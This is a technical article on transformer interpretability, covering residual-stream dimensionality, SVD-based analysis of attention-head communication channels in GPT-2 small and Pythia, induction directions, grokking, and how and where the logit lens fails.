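Nobody knows how many dimensions a model ought to need for natural text, but we can calculate the number for an artificial source of tokens. One such source is a hidden Markov model, which has a hidden state that changes at random and influences which token comes out. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the state, but can keep a probability for each possible state and update it by Bayes' rule. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief.

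Suppose a source has states A and B. It emits the token "1" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and then switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who gives A a 50% chance and then sees a "1" raises that chance to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 82%. After accounting for a possible switch, the observer believes the next state is A with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 75%.

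A belief over three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it has two free numbers and lies in a triangle. For some sources, the beliefs that occur form a fractal within the triangle. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to predict tokens from such sources and recovered the beliefs, including the fractal, with a linear map from the residual stream. In some cases the information was spread over the residual stream at several layers. The recovered beliefs contain more than the next-token prediction because they determine the probabilities of the entire future sequence.

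The number of dimensions grows quickly when a source has several parts. Three parts with nine states each have 9³ = 729 joint states, so a general belief needs 728 numbers. If the beliefs about the parts are independent, the model can store each one separately, which takes 3 × 8 = 24 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that models trained on large amounts of data face strong pressure to split up their knowledge this way.

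Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the same holds for parts that influence one another. In one of their sources, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. They trained four-layer transformers on this source and compared the final residual stream with the exact beliefs. With three or more agents, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance was within one of the number needed if the beliefs were stored separately. Storing them jointly would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents, or 2.5 to 11 times as many.

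Changing the width of the stream had almost no effect on how many dimensions the activations occupy. With three agents, models of width 60, 120 and 240 all needed five components for 80% of the variance, and the count at 95% was also nearly constant. In these models, the source determines the number of dimensions. The count of five is well below the theoretical 24 because the beliefs vary much more along some directions than others and the threshold leaves out the last 20% of the variance.

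Hiding information from the model can increase the dimension. In another source with two agents, an observer who sees all the tokens needs 8 dimensions, but one who sees only one agent's tokens needs about 22, because the beliefs no longer separate. The trained models needed 16 components on average for 95% of the variance when they saw all the tokens, and 27 when they saw only one agent's.

A good linear fit alone proves little in these experiments. In one two-agent source, a linear map recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before any training, and at least 0.998 after it. The interventions are stronger evidence. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent in the stream with the belief from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implies. However, all these models are small and were given sequences of only eight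 tokens and a start marker.

Counting components also misses features in superposition. A model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, but the rank of its activations cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Activations of rank 40 can therefore represent hundreds of features if few of them are active at once.

### Dimensions that affect the output

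Activations may vary along a direction that the rest of the network ignores, and the output may be very sensitive to a direction along which activations hardly vary. We can measure this sensitivity by adding a small vector v to the stream and observing how far the prediction moves. For small v, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv

where G is a d × d matrix that depends on the layer and the text. Its eigenvalues measure how sensitive the prediction is to each direction.

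*FishBack* (2026) computed all 768 eigenvalues for 100 contexts at each layer of GPT-2 small. The effective rank is about 18 directions at layer 3 (2.4% of the width) and about 131 at layer 11 (17%). In models with 8 billion parameters it is in single digits, but that calculation keeps only the 50 strongest directions, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 50.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, traced how small changes in the residual stream affect its final state, before the output step. The Jacobian of a block is the matrix that turns a small change in the incoming stream into the resulting change in the outgoing one. By the chain rule, the product of the Jacobians of all remaining blocks gives the effect on the final stream. They computed Jacobians on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and summarised each product by its effective rank, calculated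 from its squared singular values.

The effective rank is about 436 out of 4,096 for the last block of Llama 3.1 8B alone, and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. It falls most steeply in the early layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, the product over 42 blocks has an effective rank of 5.9.

OLMo 3 7B has public checkpoints from before and during training, which provide a control. The Jacobian across all its blocks has an effective rank of about 326 at random initialisation and about 42 after training. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a fall of two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold. Their figure fits only if the trained model's rank across all blocks is compared with that of the untrained model's last block, which is about 4,006. Multiplying the blocks' Jacobians therefore narrows the range of directions considerably even without training, and training narrows it further.

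They then looked for which part of the Jacobians was responsible. The eigenvalues of a matrix don't determine its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are 10.1 and 0.1, so its effective rank is close to 1. Replacing the 10 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and raises the effective rank to 2.

A Schur decomposition separates these two components in any square matrix. Removing the off-diagonal component from every block's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The same changes made little difference in untrained OLMo. The narrowing thus depends mostly on how the trained blocks feed one direction into another, although an effective rank of 45.4 is still low for a space of 4,096 dimensions.

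Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven input directions "survive end-to-end". Their measurement doesn't support a claim that strong, because effective rank describes how unequal the gains are, not how many are large enough to matter. If one direction has a gain of 100 and the other 4,095 each have a gain of 1, the effective rank is about 20, yet every direction reaches the final stream without being weakened.

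The sensitive directions can also differ from text to text. If each text has seven but no two texts share them, the directions from a thousand texts could together span the whole stream. Averaging the Jacobians over texts first can hide effects, since a change that raises a coordinate in half of the texts and lowers it equally in the other half averages to zero. The Jacobian lens uses such an average as a readout, so it can miss such effects.

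### Low variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of their effect on later layers. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 but a weight of 50 towards some token's logit. The first accounts for 99.99% of their combined variance, but only the second affects the prediction, typically shifting that token's logit by 5.

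*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* found that real models also depend on their weaker directions. The residual stream needed 96.9% of its dimensions to recover 99% of the loss, an even larger share than the MLP outputs needed. Deleting a stream's many low-variance directions can therefore reduce accuracy even when its effective rank is low.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied how variance relates to prediction in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The direction that raises the logit of the predicted token was nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance. Guda removed this direction from the stream, then two successive groups of high-variance directions, and called the remainder the complement. It contains thousands of directions, each with little variance and little direct effect on the next token.

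Disrupting the first group changed the output at once, and disrupting the second changed it several tokens later. Disrupting the complement also damaged generation, so generation depends on it even though it barely affects the current logits directly. But the complement is far larger than the other groups, so this doesn't show that a typical direction in it matters much. The method also limits each high-variance group to 2 to 12 directions, so the prediction-related part could never exceed 25 dimensions. This weakens the claim that it stays narrow as models grow.

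Low variance is not evidence that a direction matters either. In the toy models of Ehrlich and colleagues, linear probes sometimes picked up low-variance directions that tracked the belief but had little effect on the prediction. Changing the stream along those directions did not work reliably. The interventions succeeded after the researchers instead fitted a map from the beliefs to the stream, which finds the directions in which the stream moves when a belief changes.

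## Which subspaces attention heads and MLPs read and write

The weights show which directions of the stream each part of the model can read or write on any text, while activations show which directions vary on a given set of texts. Each attention head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream, so we can check from the weights whether a later head reads the directions an earlier one writes.

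### Decomposing a head and an MLP

In GPT-2 small, the product of a head's output matrix W_O and value matrix W_V, W_OV = W_O W_V, has 768 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head copies passes through 64 numbers. SVD writes this product as a sum of components:

W_OV = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each component projects the input onto v, multiplies the result by σ, and writes it along u. The head therefore reads from the v directions and writes to the u directions. Suppose a head in three dimensions has one component, with σ = 2, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u = (0, 0, 1). The input (5, 0, 7) has a projection of 3 along v, so the head writes (0, 0, 6). The 7 has no effect on the output, which always lies along the third axis.

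The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends. The attention score between the vector x at the attending position and the vector y at the attended position, before scaling and softmax, is

xᵀW_QK y = σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄·x)(v₆₄·y)

Here the head reads along both sets of directions, u at one position and v at the other, and writes nothing. A component raises the score if x and y have large parts of the same sign along its two directions. Pythia models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the matrix changes with the distance between tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) solves this by applying the rotation to the stream vectors, which leaves one matrix per head.

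Unlike an attention head, an MLP has no single matrix that maps what it reads to what it writes. We can decompose its input matrix to find the directions it reads most strongly and its output matrix to find those it writes most strongly, but the nonlinear function between them prevents us from pairing these directions. For example, suppose a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and outputs zero if the sum is negative. It outputs 2 for the input (2, 0) and 0 for (0, −3), but for their sum, (2, −3), it outputs 0 instead of 2. The pairing is exact only for single neurons, since each reads along one direction and writes along one. In GPT-2 small, both MLP matrices can also have rank 768, the full width of the residual stream, so an MLP isn't confined to a smaller subspace.

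Singular vectors don't necessarily represent meaningful features. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their singular vectors within the plane they span and get an equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, the plane may be meaningful while the individual directions are arbitrary. Singular vectors are also orthogonal, so if a head reads two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, the singular vectors can't align with both.

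### Word lists and how to test them

We can interpret a direction by multiplying it by the unembedding and listing the highest-scoring tokens. *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (Millidge and Black, 2022) did this for singular vectors. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that earlier work found interpretable singular vectors in value-output and MLP matrices but not in query-key matrices. This makes sense because query-key directions only affect where a head attends and need not correspond to any output token.

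Judging such lists by eye provides only weak evidence. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 components each, and each written direction has two ends, which gives 18,432 lists. If 1% of them looked coherent by chance, there would be about 184 such lists. Related words also tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even a random direction can produce a list that seems to have a theme. A fair test would mix in lists from random directions without telling the judges which are which. Even then, a coherent list wouldn't show that the head ever writes strongly along that direction.

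Franco, Rohr and colleagues used a stricter test on query-key directions. For each direction, they collected passages that strongly activated it and had a language model write a short description of what the passages had in common. A judge model then checked the description against those passages and random ones. They counted a direction as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the activating passages than for the random ones, after correcting for many tests. Directions passed in 63% of 13,406 cases in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. All the cases came from a single task, and passing only means that the description does better than chance. Still, the results suggest that query-key directions can have describable roles even if their word lists look meaningless.

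### Overlap and its chance level

Principal angles measure how two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB. The cosines are all 1 for identical subspaces and all 0 for orthogonal ones.

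For example, one plane in three dimensions contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their principal cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the mean squared cosine is 0.68. Two random planes in three dimensions average 0.67, so this overlap is close to what chance would produce.

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures on average k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream therefore have a mean squared cosine of 64/768, or about 0.083. The largest of the 64 cosines is much higher, at roughly 0.55, so a researcher who reports only the best-aligned pair of directions can mistake chance for a connection.

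Principal angles ignore how strongly a head uses each direction. Elhage and colleagues' composition score includes this strength. For a writer with matrix W and a later reader with matrix R, it is

C = |RW| / (|R||W|)

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between all the directions written and all those read. The weights are each direction's share of its matrix's summed squared singular values. Under a random rotation of either matrix, the mean of C² is exactly 1/d for any singular values, or 0.0013 in GPT-2 small. For two neurons, C is simply the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

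What a head writes can change a later head's queries, keys or values. Researchers call these effects query, key and value composition, and each has its own score because each uses a different reading matrix.

### Why whole-matrix scores missed known connections

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested composition scores on connections between attention heads that others had already established by experiment. These connections are used in indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small should complete a text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to a mover head, which then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

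Whole-matrix scores did not reliably rank these connections above connections between random heads. Even a perfect one-direction connection can be hard to find with such a score, because many pairs of trained heads score higher. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one, while the rest overlap by chance. The shared direction is only one of the 4,096 pairs of directions in the average, so it raises C² by about 16%, from 0.00130 to 0.00151. By Wang's formula for the spread under random rotation, that is about 8 standard deviations above the mean. This would stand out if trained heads were otherwise oriented at random, but for query composition in GPT-2 small, Wang found 61% of head pairs at least 2 standard deviations above chance, with a median of 18 for that group.

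Merullo and colleagues therefore split the writing head into its SVD components and scored each one separately. In the example above, the shared component has a C² of 1/64 with the reading head, 12 times the chance level. In GPT-2 small, component 2 of head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from 0) had a score with the mover head, 9.9, that was 5 standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. All four inhibition heads had a similar dominant component. The duplicate-token head, 3.0, connects to the inhibition heads through two components.

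The method found no such component for key composition between a previous-token head, 4.11, and an induction head, 5.5. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it needs information about which token came before each position. Yet Wang, using whole matrices, ranks 4.11 as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head. The two results are compatible if the connection is spread over many directions, so that the total is high but no single component dominates.

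### What changing the channels does

Merullo and colleagues define the inhibition score as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the dominant component of a single inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. They also kept only one component in every inhibition head. The score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components that best matched the mover head, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A head's strongest direction is therefore not necessarily the one a particular later head uses.

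They then replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of its channel direction. Changing the sign and size of the multiple switched which name the mover head avoided. The effect depended on the order of the names, not on which one was repeated, so the direction encodes something like "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name". Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect.

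To see whether the model's answer also changes, they replaced the channel's content with that from a nearly identical prompt where the other name is correct. This reduced the logit difference between the two names by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. Makelov and others had earlier optimised a single direction for this task, which gave 111.5% and 45.1%, while their baseline gave −8% and 0%. The directions from the weights therefore come fairly close to the optimised one, but the model still chooses the original name in most cases. The optimised direction didn't switch most answers either, so other routes may carry some of the information.

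The same channel also affects the Laundry List task, in which the prompt names a list of objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the channel directions of three inhibition heads together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. The regions became smaller as the list grew, and they began to break up at about nine or ten objects.

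Setting the channels to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers chose the region based on the correct answer's position, so the intervention gave the model part of the answer. The gain shows that later heads can use this position signal, but not that the model could compute a better one itself.

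In Pythia 160M, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, again with a dominant component. They also used the weights to look for unknown connections in GPT-2 small. The component most strongly connected to mover head 9.9 belonged to head 8.3, but deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something other than inhibition. After "I am eating", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun if the noun named something edible, and about 5% if it didn't. A high composition score can therefore help researchers find connections to study, but it doesn't show which task uses them.

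### Which directions a head uses on a given prompt

The composition score averages over all possible inputs. Franco and Crovella instead split the attention score for one pair of tokens into its 64 terms, one for each component of the query-key matrix. They sorted the terms, discarded the largest group whose sum was zero or less, and kept the remaining large positive terms as the signal. On 256 prompts from the name task, a head that put more than half its attention on one token typically had 20 or fewer terms left, and often only two or three.

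This count alone is not strong evidence, because the same rule would typically keep two to five of 64 terms drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, given that their sum was positive. Random terms would not reproduce the consistency across prompts, however. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly uses the same set of about six components when it attends strongly, and a completely different set when it doesn't. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which fits its function of comparing whole tokens rather than detecting a single property.

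Keeping only these terms also makes it easier to trace where a signal came from. When Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head contributed to mover head 9.9 along all 64 components, many heads seemed important, and the known inhibition heads didn't stand out. Along the selected components, head 8.6 stood out clearly, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible. Removing a signal from an earlier head's output usually made the model worse at the task, and adding more of it usually made the model better. These interventions changed the residual stream only slightly. When they were made at the input of a single later head, the cosine similarity between the original and modified streams was generally above 0.999.

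Franco, Rohr and colleagues refined the method by testing every combination of an earlier write and a singular direction, and measuring how much each one changes attention after softmax. A direction that raises all tokens' scores equally then correctly counts as having no effect. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the average number of connections per prompt fell from 639 to 154, and most signals used only one singular direction.

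Their prompt-specific traces also suggest that a head doesn't have one fixed role. In GPT-2 small, the signals depend on the order of the names. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models used many of the same heads, but the signals passing through them were often different. Subspaces can therefore differ between tasks even when the same heads are active.

### A map of every connection

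Wang applied the composition score to all pairs in which a write can reach a later read, including heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, that is about 633 million pairs. The shares of head pairs at least 2 standard deviations from chance were:

| Type of composition in GPT-2 small | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

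In a randomly initialised model, only about 2% of pairs fell on either side of chance. The many pairs below chance mean that heads often write to subspaces that later heads don't read. In Pythia 160M, key and query connections above chance were already common after 1,000 training steps, but those below chance first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and then kept increasing.

If nearly half of all head pairs are well above chance, random orientation is too weak a baseline for identifying particular connections. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same composition type and the same number of layers apart. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections. A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five groups. One group contained 30 heads, including the five with the strongest induction behaviour.

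To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small's loss is about 12.6 nats on the first block and 0.2 on the copy, and the difference measures induction. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this difference, while doing the same to random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the difference, so other members of the group can partly replace them.

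The map also shows direct connections between neurons. Among 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, Wang found 140,927 with an absolute cosine above 0.2 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Of the pairs Wang found, 2,066 had a cosine of at least 0.5. The activations in these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Neurons also contribute to induction, but no small set is essential. Holding constant the activations of the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to the induction heads removed 19.5% of induction, and doing so for only the top 100 removed less than 1%.

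### Two directions that induction depends on

The map can also rank directions in the stream. Wang's reader–writer analysis computes XXᵀ for every query, key, value, output, embedding and unembedding matrix X. It divides each product by its trace, so that large matrices don't count more than small ones, and adds the results. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the directions that the model's parts share most.

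Wang selected the two of the top ten with the highest ratio of position information to token information, because induction depends on token order. GPT-2 has a learned position matrix for this purpose, but Pythia doesn't, so Wang estimated one from activations on random tokens. The selection in Pythia therefore doesn't come from the weights alone.

Deleting a direction means subtracting the stream's component along it at the input of every layer and before the output step. The table compares the effects of deleting different pairs of directions, with the increase in loss on ordinary text given in nats.

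| Directions deleted | Induction lost, GPT-2 small | Increase in text loss | Induction lost, Pythia 160M | Increase in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader–writer analysis | 92.3% | 1.6 | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Top two principal components of activations | 87.4% | 7.0 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Two largest outlier dimensions | 57.5% | 4.2 | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Top two directions of the position matrix | 31.3% | 0.4 | 32.1% | 4.2 |
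| Two random directions (median of five pairs) | 0.2% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.2 |

The random pairs are a weak control because most pairs of directions carry little of the stream's content. The principal components are a better control, and in GPT-2 small deleting them removes almost as much induction as deleting the reader–writer pair. The case for the reader–writer pair in that model therefore depends on its deletion harming other predictions less. Deleting the pair raised loss on the first block of random tokens only from 12.56 to 12.84, while loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Deleting the principal components raised first-block loss to 18.40, a sign of general damage.

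In Pythia 160M, the same method is much less selective. Deleting the two directions raises loss by 8.1 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 3,300, so the model can hardly predict text afterward. Nearly everything the model does depends on these directions, including induction. In the four other models Wang tested, up to Pythia 6.9B, the deletion removed 82% to 90% of induction and raised loss by 1.3 to 9.7 nats.

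Deleting two random directions from GPT-Neo 125M removed 60% to 98% of its induction, so without this control almost any pair would have looked critical. Wang therefore excluded the model from the comparison.

### Changes that look like learning

Controls are just as important when a subspace changes during training. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) studied small networks that learn modular addition, including a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. Such networks can memorise their training examples early but solve new ones only thousands of steps later, which is known as grokking.

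The effective rank of the MLP's input matrix fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked, and by 15% to 23% in networks that memorised without ever grokking. Because the rank fell in both groups, only a much larger fall is a sign of generalisation. A measure of how periodic the hidden units are does not distinguish the groups, since it rises before grokking but also in every network that never groks.

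The number of directions a solution seems to need also depends on how we measure success. In an MLP trained with squared error, Mehendale and Chopra could reduce one weight matrix to 65 of its 128 singular directions without losing accuracy. Keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took 122 to 127 directions. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network with a wide margin can lose many directions it still uses before its answers change. In the transformer, the number needed to preserve the outputs did fall, from at least 27 per matrix before grokking to between 8 and 13 afterwards.

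Their causal test limited a matrix's rank by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices. This factorization changes the timing of grokking even when it doesn't limit the rank, so they needed a full-rank network factored the same way as a control. Low rank didn't speed up grokking relative to that control, though it would have seemed to in a comparison with an ordinary network.

### What would count as specialisation

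Showing that a subspace specialises in some function requires evidence of overlap above chance, a selective causal effect and stability across training seeds. Exceeding the random overlap of 0.083 is only a minimum requirement, because training moves most head pairs away from that level. Comparison with similar pairs in the same trained model is a stricter test. We also can't infer from high overlap what the shared directions carry, as the connection from head 8.3 shows.

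A causal effect is selective if changing the subspace alters one ability much more than others, and much more than an equally large change elsewhere does. There is good evidence that the inhibition channel in GPT-2 small is selective, because moving along it in either direction switches which name the mover head avoids, but the interventions cover only names and lists of objects. The two induction directions have a measured effect on ordinary text, and this effect is fairly good evidence of selectivity in GPT-2 small but poor evidence in Pythia 160M.

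Stability across training seeds has been tested least. Wang's groups of heads are similar across ten seeds of the clustering algorithm, but all ten clusterings use the same trained weights. GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have an inhibition head with one dominant component, which is encouraging, but each model is a single training run, and the two also differ in data and architecture.

Directions are hard to compare between runs because the same subspace can lie along different axes in each. We could first fit a rotation that aligns the two streams, but a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, so the fit itself can create agreement. Mehendale and Chopra faced this problem on a smaller scale with MLPs. After a rotation, their MLPs shared a hidden representation across seeds, but not with networks trained on another task or on random labels, so the fitting alone doesn't explain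 the agreement.

For attention heads, we can compare quantities that the rotation doesn't affect. We could take several training runs of a Pythia model that differ only in seed, locate the inhibition heads in each, check whether a single component dominates the connection to the mover head, and measure how much inhibition disappears when that component is deleted.

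## How the logit lens works and where it fails

The logit lens shows what a given stream vector implies about the next token, whereas weights and singular vectors show which directions a model's parts use. It applies the model's output step to the stream at an intermediate layer, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. nostalgebraist (2020) named the method in the post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter on that post pointed to a paper on BERT that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

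### Setting the later writes to zero

Let h be the stream after some block, and let u₁, …, u_k be the writes of the k blocks that follow. The model's logits are then

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h + u₁ + … + u_k)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens by setting all the later writes to zero:

lens probabilities = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h))

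LayerNorm here means the final one, just before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, the formula gives 13 readouts per token, one from the starting vector and one after each block. The last readout must equal the model's output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt. The check catches the common mistake of normalising the last state when the software has already done so.

The lens needs no training, but it sets the later blocks' writes to zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later blocks lower the logit of "the" by 3 on every text, earlier blocks can push that logit 3 too high without harming the final prediction, and the lens then overstates the odds of "the" by a factor of about 20. The lens also leaves out everything that later attention heads would bring in from other positions.

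### Why an early readout can make sense

The logit lens needs directions in the residual stream to keep the same meaning from the intermediate layer to the end. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and still violate this condition. If every block rotated the stream before adding its write, and later parts of the model compensated for the rotation, no information would be lost, but W_U would read the wrong directions at every layer except the last. A single rotation shared by the whole model wouldn't affect the lens, so the individual axes don't need to be meaningful.

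Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect this. Each block only adds to the stream, so a direction keeps its meaning unless some layer changes it. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many layers, because it penalises the squares of the weights. One layer with a weight of 4 incurs a penalty of 16, while four layers with a weight of 1 each incur a total penalty of 4. If the model builds its prediction in small steps, part of it should be visible early.

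Belrose and colleagues looked for such small steps in Pythia 6.9B. They computed the cosine between what each layer adds to the stream and the gradient of the loss, which is negative if the addition moves the stream in a direction that lowers the loss. It was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but only 5% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of dimensions had a cosine below −0.0006. Deleting any one layer other than the first barely changed the perplexity.

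These results support gradual refinement, but they don't guarantee that the lens can decode the residual stream. The lens deletes all later layers rather than just one. A layer's write to the stream can also lower the loss by supplying information that a later layer uses, and the unembedding may be unable to decode that information directly.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The examples in the 2020 post come mainly from running GPT-2 XL on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In very early layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a shallow guess with the right part of speech or register. A fairly good guess usually appeared around the middle of the network, and later layers refined it. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at an early layer and later became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token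 was "million" and finally a comma, although the correct word was "billion".

The top token alone does not show all of this convergence. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was often already among the leading candidates, even when another token ranked first.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to the starting vector roughly returns the input token. After the first block, that token was no longer the top prediction, and the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input, measured by KL divergence from the final output. The post's first interpretation was that the model discards its input almost at once.

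Readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance. The readout at the embedding puts nearly all its probability on the input token, so almost any other prediction has an enormous divergence from it, which inflates the apparent jump at the first block. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input instead. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, so it may have remained in the stream after it left the top of the list.

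A copying example shows why the difference matters. The text began with a sentence about one meaning of "plasma". A second sentence repeated the phrase "when people say" and stopped just before "plasma" was due again. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted the word, but the lens ranked it low until the last layers. At the word's first appearance, the input token stayed unusually visible through the layers, so attention heads in later layers could have copied it from there. If they did, the answer was not in the final position's stream until late. The post suggests that early layers preserve rare tokens for such copying, but notes that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 passage were not well preserved.

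### An answer the lens cannot read

The lens can also miss an answer that is already in the stream it reads. Take a model with a three-dimensional stream, RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and a vocabulary of two tokens. The logit of "cat" is the first normalised coordinate and the logit of "dog" is the second. Neither token reads the third. Three successive blocks leave the stream in these states:

| Stream | After RMSNorm | Lens with RMSNorm | Lens without RMSNorm |
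|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1.73, 0, 0) | cat 0.85 | cat 0.73 |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0.77, 0, 1.55) | cat 0.68 | cat 0.73 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (0.46, 1.39, 0.93) | dog 0.72 | dog 0.88 |

The second block computes the answer, "dog", and stores it as a 2 in the third coordinate. The third block reads that coordinate and writes (0, 3, 0). The lens still returns "cat" after the second block, because no row of the unembedding reads the third coordinate. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.85 to 0.68 only because the second block's write lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks the first coordinate.

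Someone looking only at the lens would conclude that the third block determined the answer. The second block's write causes the drop in confidence, but the drop doesn't indicate "dog". A write of (0, 0, −2) would cause exactly the same drop, even if the third block used it as a signal for something else.

The logit lens can miss information that real models store. Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition channel in GPT-2 small that carries a signal to a later head about which of two names to avoid, and this signal need not resemble the unembedding of either name. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens can also show a token that does not affect the output, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the method correlational because a readable token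 does not prove that later layers use it.

### Norm growth and formulas without normalisation

Normalisation discards length, so the lens's readout stays the same when every component of the stream grows by the same factor. The states (1, 0, 2) and (10, 0, 20) both give "cat" a probability of 0.68. The readout changes only if some components grow relative to others, as in the second step of the example. The roughly eightfold growth of the norm in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't by itself make its late readouts more confident.

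This holds only if the formula includes the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) both omit it, writing the lens as W_U·h. If the code follows that formula, making the stream eight times as long without changing its direction multiplies every logit difference by eight. A difference of 0.5 between two tokens then becomes 4, and the leading token's probability rises from 0.62 to 0.98. On a plot, the model would appear to become more certain with depth.

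Length doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, so this error doesn't affect uses that depend only on the ranking. *Fragile Reasoning*, for example, looks for the first layer at which the top token differs between a question and a reworded version.

Omitting LayerNorm's learned gain can change which token ranks first. Suppose the logits of two tokens each equal a different coordinate of the normalised stream, with values of 1.2 and 1.0. The first token ranks higher without the gain. Gains of 0.5 and 2 change the values to 0.6 and 2.0, so the second ranks higher. The plots in the 2020 post use the stream after LayerNorm's rescaling but before its learned gain and bias, whereas the formula of Belrose and colleagues includes both. Published readouts of the same model can therefore differ, unless the gain has already been built into the unembedding.

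### Directions with little effect on the logits

Singular value decomposition shows how blind the unembedding is in each direction. For a normalised stream z, it gives

W_U z = σ₁(v₁·z)u₁ + … + σ_d(v_d·z)u_d

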